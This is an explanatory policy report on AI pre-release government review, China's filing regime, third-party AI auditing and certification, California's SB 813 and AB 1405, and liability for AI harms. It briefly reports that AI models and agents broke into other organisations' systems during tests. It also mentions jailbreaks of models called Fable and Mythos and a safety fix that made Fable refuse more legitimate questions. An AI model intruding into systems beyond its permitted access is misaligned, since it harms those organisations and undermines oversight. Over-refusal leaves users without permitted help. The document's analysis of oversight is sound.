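Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It wanted to know the rules, who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the reviews had. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

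The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the reply. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. Officials pointed to a draft of an executive order from May as the legal authority for the reviews, and they withheld that draft too.

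The administration has given inconsistent reasons for keeping the framework secret. In September, a White House spokesperson said that the administration wouldn't broadcast things merely because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

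### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of fewer than 400 words. By then, several of these companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The accord commits each company to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board would oversee both checks.

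The accord covers the period before release, which a review of finished models can miss. But according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord, and no agency supervises compliance. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. The companies choose their own auditors, the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test, and a bad audit wouldn't stop a release.

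The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might still punish companies that publicly make these promises and then break them, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The same article criticises the accord for leaving open when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene, which the companies had been unable to predict in June.

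The accord's signatories agreed to some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim for their board committees to have met, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

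### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one, because the government decides which models need review, who gets early access and, in effect, when the public gets access. The Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing in some ways, because an agency like the FDA has to work within a statute, give reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get Fable back.

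The term "licensing" overstates what the law requires. Anthropic could lawfully release Fable without asking permission, and developers of open-weight models don't even face a voluntary review. But the term describes the practical position of a few large companies with closed models quite well. Officials can shut down their expensive products within hours, so these companies would be reckless to ignore a request to wait.

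Cato also claims that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case isn't evidence of this, since Anthropic had let the government test the model before release. But cooperating didn't protect the company from the suspension, which may be worse for developers. At the time, the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to designate it a supply chain risk. This doesn't prove that the suspension was punishment, but outsiders can't rule it out without published reasons.

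Parts of the government's security case are strong. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government worries about. A list of trusted partners could tell spies whom to target for early access to a model. If someone found a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos can do, a three-week hearing would be far too slow. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model.

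The security case supports secret tests and fast action, but not secret rules or a permanent lack of standards and appeals. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a regularly updated measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Officials could also give a developer written reasons in confidence, and they could suspend a model immediately if they had to justify the decision to a court soon afterwards. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

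### China's assessment and filing

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that American vetting could come to resemble China's. It says the Chinese government has a veto over AI products and their output. China's system is stricter, but its rules are much easier to find.

China's basic rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any public chatbot.

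Although the process is called "filing", in practice it works as approval. The company assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can test the service before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. A company that builds a product on a model that has already completed this process usually needs only a simpler registration.

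The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out what to test. It is formally a recommended standard, but it serves as the benchmark for the assessment. Its main pass marks closely follow those in a technical document from February 2024:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
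| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row shows that the standard also limits how often a model may refuse legitimate questions. Without this limit, a company could pass the other tests by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive. The American government has published no such limit, and Anthropic's fix for Fable made the model refuse more legitimate questions.

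The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, damaging the country's image or promoting separatism, and also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers, and none of the 31 risks is the ability to break into computers or design a pathogen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document that reached its second version in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control over AI, but it sets no pass mark for filing.

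The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one unacceptable answer about 65 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for working instructions for an attack. The American government applied a far stricter standard to Fable, though for a different kind of risk, when it objected to the model over a single narrow jailbreak.

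The Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the new rules took effect. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. Even so, the CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

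### Delay, discretion and enforcement

The American delays were short by the standards of drug regulation, at 19 days for Fable and at least 12 for GPT-5.6. The larger problem was that nobody could plan for them. A business that built its software on Fable lost it within hours and had no idea when it would return. A known wait of 30 days might have done less harm, because the business wouldn't have started to depend on the model. Chinese developers seem to have waited longer, at least at first, but they knew to expect the wait, and it didn't stop hundreds of services from reaching the market.

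The Chinese system also suggests that published standards only partly limit officials' discretion. A developer can read the pass marks and run most of the tests in advance, which no American developer can do with the NSA's classified tests. But someone still has to judge whether an answer damages the country's image, and a company may not learn why officials disagreed with its own assessment. To restrain officials, a system must also require them to give reasons and let companies appeal. The American arrangement has had neither published pass marks nor a clear way to appeal.

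Both governments can enforce their decisions against closed models. Anthropic switched off Fable the same day it received the directive. But export controls are a clumsy way to regulate a model, since they depend on the user's nationality rather than how they use the model. China has more suitable tools, such as blocking foreign websites and pressuring app stores. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

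Open-weight models fall largely outside both systems. The American framework exempts them, and China's filing duty applies to public services in mainland China, not to publishing weights alone. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model for anyone in the world to download without either system requiring a test of whether it can help someone attack a hospital.

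## How certification works and why certifiers fail

Officials make the final judgement in both the American reviews and China's filing system. Under certification, someone outside government makes it, usually a private firm that the developer hires. This works only if the firm is willing to deny certification to a paying client, and there is good evidence that many certifiers aren't.

### From standard to certificate

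Certification begins with a standard, written by a government agency, an industry committee or a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The writers have to turn a general aim, such as keeping criminals from using a model to break into computers, into something a tester can measure. In the earlier hypothetical example, the standard allowed 2 successful attacks in 400 attempts.

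Next, an accreditor, often a government department, decides who may certify. It checks that each applicant has the skills and independence for the work, and can later suspend or remove a certifier. Without this step, buyers would have to judge the certifier as well as the model.

The developer then picks an accredited certifier and signs a contract that sets the fee, the scope of the work and the certifier's access. The certifier tests the model, reads documents and interviews staff. If it finds a fault, the developer usually gets a chance to fix it before a second test. The certifier then issues or withholds the certificate.

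A certifier's refusal often stays private, so the developer can try another certifier. Suppose honest certifiers each pass 10 per cent of harmful models by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can take a harmful model to three of them has a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one certificate. Requiring developers to disclose refusals would remove much of this advantage.

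A voluntary certificate matters only if buyers, insurers and courts favor developers that hold one. The more they do, the more a developer will pay for a certificate, whether or not its model meets the standard.

Certifiers and accreditors also judge different things, which buyers can easily confuse:

| Subject | Meaning of the certificate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A model | This version passed these tests | Later versions, and dangers that nobody tested for |
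| A developer's procedures | The company has a process for finding and fixing dangers, and follows it | Whether any particular model is safe |
| An auditor | This body has the skills and independence to judge others | Whether it is right about a given model |

A certificate for a developer's procedures stays useful longer than one for a model, because developers change their models often. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad model.

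### Who pays the certifier

A certifier that refuses a certificate may lose the client. Suppose a developer pays its certifier $3 million a year and would normally stay for five years, so the relationship is worth $15 million. If a refusal has a 50 per cent chance of driving the developer to a rival, it costs the certifier $7.5 million on average. If wrongly issuing the certificate has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a public disaster that costs the certifier $100 million in damages and lost business, it costs $5 million on average, so the certifier makes more money by issuing the certificate.

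A government could change this result in several ways. It could check the certifier's work. If that doubled the chance of exposure, a wrong certificate would cost $10 million on average, and refusal would be cheaper. Making the certifier pay more after a disaster would have a similar effect. Or the government could assign certifiers itself, so that they lost nothing by refusing. Many auditors are honest and would never make this calculation, but they may lose clients to auditors who do.

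Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested reforms of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the economists worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, selecting that half at random.

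In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories (back-checks). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. If every factory that the auditors reported as over the limit really was, then 56 per cent of the factories with clean reports (52 of every 93) were over it too. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report, since the rate among all factories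 was 59 per cent.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

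This is the best evidence available on how to fix the problem, but it has limits. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The central fund also paid auditors more than factories usually did, which would have made careful work more affordable. And a second team can get a definite answer by measuring a chimney again, whereas it is much harder to back-check an auditor's opinion that an AI company manages its risks well.

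### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device without a certificate from a "notified body", which is usually a private firm that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997.

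PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland generally announced its inspections in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the gel and the paperwork. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

PIP soon went into liquidation, which left TÜV Rheinland as one of the few defendants with money. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it and argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or search a manufacturer's business records. It had to investigate only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the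 requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

A French court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the company negligent. So whether the certifier had to pay depended on the country, and even in France the question took more than a decade to resolve. A certifier that faces such a distant and uncertain penalty has little financial reason to give up a client now.

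PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, which had followed the usual practice at the time of auditing a manufacturer's procedures mainly through what the manufacturer chose to show. An AI developer could deceive an auditor in the same way, by keeping unfavorable test results out of the files. EU law now requires surprise inspections of device manufacturers at least once every five years, though manufacturers still choose their notified bodies.

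### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA certifies new aircraft itself, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had around 45 staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first planned to let MCAS move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know how far the software's role had grown, and Boeing's manuals for pilots left MCAS out. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

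A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of several problems and had not told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Unlike TÜV Rheinland at PIP, the representatives had excellent access to the product and its engineers, but they depended on Boeing for their careers.

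Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About $1.8 billion of this went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. The FAA paid no damages. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984, in a case about another airliner, that people can't sue the federal government for negligence in how it checks aircraft designs.

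The 737 MAX is an awkward case for both regimes. Boeing needed government approval and faced enormous liability, yet neither prevented the crashes. The approval was weak partly because the FAA relied on people whom Boeing paid. Boeing's managers apparently didn't think a crash was likely enough for the threat of damages to change their decisions.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The main argument for putting private certifiers in charge of AI, despite this record, is that governments may be even worse at the job. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark make this argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), saying that officials lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them quickly enough.

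In their design, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so regulators have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking models. If a regulator fails to achieve the required results, the government can take away its licence.

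Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is a kind of safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a developer that meets a stated standard.

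However, certifiers may compete on leniency. A developer that must buy supervision, or that wants legal protection, has reason to prefer the most lenient certifier the government will accept. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this. In principle it could, because losing a licence would hurt a private regulator far more than losing a client.

Officials must be able to recognise a bad private regulator, even though the scheme assumes they lack expertise. Measuring results helps, since officials can count accidents without understanding how a model works, but it helps much less with rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator allows a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one allows 0.2 per cent. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has an 82 per cent chance, so officials who waited for results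 would usually be unable to tell them apart.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market in which the government pays private regulators. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adapt to how hard regulators look, and regulators then have little reason to develop better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default, except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government would still need a way to discover what regulators missed, such as Gujarat's back-checks.

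### SB 813 loses its legal shield

California came close to adopting something like Ball's bargain. The first version of Senate Bill 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional.

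The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives an example of how far the bill's protection from liability went. A company puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars onto public roads anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Neither the software's developer nor the company would have owed the family anything, even if both were negligent. The certifier's only punishment would have been to lose its designation.

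The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general couldn't have modified their plans. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies had the necessary expertise. With so few qualified bodies, a government might hesitate to remove a bad certifier because the others might be unable to take over its clients.

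Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it left terms such as "heightened care" unclear. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard, so an automatic defence was unnecessary.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025. A certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. Someone suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption was worth much less to developers than the original protection. Companies that deployed a certified model lost their protection altogether.

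By June 2026, the bill no longer contained the presumption and would have created a seven-member state commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission would have published a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for models that went well beyond the minimum. The final law drops the commission and both standards.

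Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law on 9 September 2026. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their skills and how they handle conflicts of interest. A developer may pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

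The law doesn't require audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A law-firm article on Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The Consumer Attorneys thought courts could do much the same without the bill. An audit may also hurt a developer that ignores its findings, since a claimant could use them to show that the developer knew about a danger.

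The law now certifies the auditor rather than the model. It also defines the relevant audits as checks of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, whereas the June version covered audits of the model itself. A developer could therefore get a good report on its procedures even if no one has tested whether its latest model helps hackers.

### AB 1405 and the independence of auditors

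On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which regulates everyone who performs these audits. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct them. Under the independence rules Mondaq lists, an auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't review its own earlier work or assign an audit to someone who was responsible for the same subject at the client during the previous 12 months.

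Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report has to describe the results, the limits of the audit and how to fix any deficiencies. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because they already answer to their own regulator.

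CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company might therefore go easy on it and apply soon afterwards.

Bauer-Kahan herself has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Her law addresses unusual ties between an auditor and a client, such as shared investments, but still lets the client pay the auditor's ordinary fee.

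Auditors also need the company's cooperation, because they can learn little from employees who won't talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

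### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, soon after signing these laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up their work. The order followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires, and the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Until the agency publishes its criteria, no auditor can obtain the new designation.

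The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on whether auditors should work inside AI companies and verify their safety reports. Another question was whether developers should have to build in an emergency "kill switch". Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

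The agencies finished their report on time, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and its proposal resembles her regulatory markets. The state would set baseline standards. Licensed private organisations would turn these into tests, assess models throughout training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Audits would become compulsory for developers of the most advanced models.

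But the report relies less on the market than Hadfield and Clark's original design. It recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies keep working with them. This pressure doesn't come only from a desire for profit, since METR is a nonprofit and evaluators can't do their job without access to the leading models.

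Random assignment of auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because the state would have very few qualified auditors to assign, and some might specialise in hacking and others in biology. Even so, it would stop developers from dropping auditors for being strict, which seems more valuable than any of AB 1405's rules on outside interests.

The report also recommends letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, subject to later court review. None of the recommendations has legal force unless the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Audits in California therefore remain voluntary as of December 2026.

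### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has already gone further than California with SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. Developers with something to hide won't be able to decline an audit, as they can in California. Careful developers will be at less of a disadvantage because every covered company will have to pay for audits.

Making audits compulsory can also increase demand for lenient auditors, because a developer that wants no scrutiny can no longer avoid hiring an auditor and looks for an undemanding one instead. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet the reports were nearly useless until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. An audit requirement also has limited effect if a developer can still release its model after a bad report.

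New York is trying to avoid the problem by using public researchers. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state-run programme at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test advanced AI systems. They don't need to please an AI company to get their next contract. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it can't examine a model before release unless the developer gives it access.

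## Liability for harm after release

A developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm its model causes can ignore an auditor's bad report. Courts award damages only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying them gives a developer a reason to prevent the harm.

### The care model

The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model of that choice. Let x be the developer's spending on care, such as testing, safeguards and monitoring. Let p(x) be the chance that the model causes harm, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less. Let h be the size of the harm. The total expected cost to society is

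x + p(x)h,

and the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. Beyond that level, an extra dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a model could cause $1 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 5 per cent if the developer takes no care, 2 per cent if it spends $10 million and 1.5 per cent if it spends $20 million. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

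| Care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 20 |

Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is the same as society's, so it spends $10 million on care, which is the best level. Under negligence, it also spends that amount if the courts require it, because spending less exposes it to damages and spending more gains it nothing.

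Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose a careful developer spends $10 million on precautions and $20 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, victims bear that harm, so the developer releases the model even if the release is worth only $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the full $30 million cost to society and wouldn't release it.

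But strict liability can also block good releases, because developers rarely capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a release would bring $40 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $25 million and users get the rest, and would cause $30 million in expected harm. Society would gain $10 million from the release, but the developer would lose $5 million, so it doesn't release the model. This problem is worst for open-weight models, which many developers give away.

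Strict liability is easier for a court to apply than negligence because the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the developer took. It would probably never learn how attentively the developer's staff had read the warnings in their logs, so a negligence standard couldn't cover that kind of care. Shavell shows that if developers can't predict what courts will require, they tend to take too much care to avoid being found negligent.

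Victims can also take precautions. A hospital that expected full compensation would have less reason to install security updates, so strict liability usually comes with a defence that reduces or removes compensation for careless victims.

### Shavell's four conditions

The liability model assumes that every victim sues and wins, and that the developer can pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points where such assumptions may fail.

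| Condition | Liability does better if | Regulation does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies know more than officials about the risk and how to reduce it | Officials know more |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm they might cause | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify who harmed them and have reason to sue | Companies often escape suit |
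| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases reach court | Checking compliance is cheaper than litigation |

The first condition mostly favours liability for general-purpose models, since developers know far more about their own models than officials do. It favours liability less when nobody understands the risk. In that case, the threat of damages can at best give developers a reason to look for possible harms, because they can't guard against a harm they don't know might happen.

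Officials can also learn from lawsuits about risks that appear only after release. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises this argument by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, who points out that regulators can watch products fail and adjust their rules instead of having to predict every failure in advance. However, regulators can learn this way only after someone has been harmed.

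Liability costs less to administer than pre-release approval when harm is rare, because courts never have to examine the many releases that hurt nobody. But each case is likely to be expensive, because both sides will hire experts to examine the model, its training and months of conversations. A negligence case needs more of this evidence than a strict liability case.

The other two conditions cause more trouble.

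### A developer that can't pay

Suppose that $60 million of precautions would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precautions would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so they are worth the cost. But a company with $4 billion in assets can lose only $4 billion. Under strict liability, the precautions would reduce its expected loss by only 1 per cent of $4 billion, or $40 million, so it would rather take the risk. The company is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance are smaller than the harm it could cause. It would need at least $6 billion in assets for the precautions to be worth the cost to it.

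Negligence works better in this case. If the company spends the $60 million, it has met the standard and owes nothing. If it doesn't, it faces a 2 per cent chance of losing $4 billion, an expected cost of $80 million. The company therefore takes care unless its assets are below $3 billion. This advantage depends on courts setting the right standard, and it disappears if the company expects to escape blame without spending the money.

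The largest developers could pay for most accidents, so the judgment-proof problem matters most for small developers and for extreme harms. A two-person company that publishes an open-weight model may have almost no assets to pay damages with, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. A rich developer can also limit what it would owe by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law makes the parent company liable as well.

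A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. That would keep out some small companies that can't pay damages, but Shavell notes that it would also exclude companies whose activities do more good than harm. Criminal penalties are another option, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the model more probably than not caused the harm. Suppose criminals attack ten hospitals, causing $10 million of damage at each. The model made three of these attacks possible, and the other seven would have happened without it, but nobody can tell which three. Each hospital can show only a 30 per cent chance that the model caused its harm, so all ten lose in court and the developer pays nothing for the $30 million of harm the model caused. If the model had made six attacks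 possible instead, every hospital would win and the developer would pay $100 million for $60 million of harm.

Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which a company pays each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that it was responsible. In the first example, the developer would pay each hospital $3 million, or $30 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. But the court has to know the probability, 30 per cent in that example, and for AI models there is usually no good way to estimate it.

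Causation can also be hard to prove when the alleged harm follows from a conversation with a model. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT told him, but not whether he would have gone to a doctor sooner without it.

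Misuse adds another person between the developer and the victim. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

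Courts often excuse a company from liability for a crime that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. This is sensible for a shop that sells kitchen knives, but it could give AI developers less reason to study misuse, because a developer that has tested whether its model will help criminals would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen that kind of help.

### Several companies in the chain

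One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into hospital software. If they share the damages, each has too little reason to be careful. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is rich enough to pay and splits the $10 billion bill equally with the software maker. Taking care now saves the developer only 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so it doesn't spend the $60 million that care would cost.

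Negligence again gives a better result in theory. If the software maker has taken due care and the developer hasn't, the developer pays the whole $10 billion, so it has good reason to spend the $60 million. But the court has to set a separate standard for each company and work out whether each one met it.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest a practical way to trace some failures. The developer keeps a copy of the original model, and investigators run the same test on it and on the adapted version. If only the adapted version gives the dangerous answer, the adaptation probably caused the failure. The test is useful but won't settle every case. If the developer made the model's refusals so fragile that ordinary retraining removed them, the original model would pass, but the developer would still deserve some of the blame.

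Companies can also use contracts to shift the cost to whichever of them has the least bargaining power. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is based partly on the finding that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying AI model.

### Small losses and many victims

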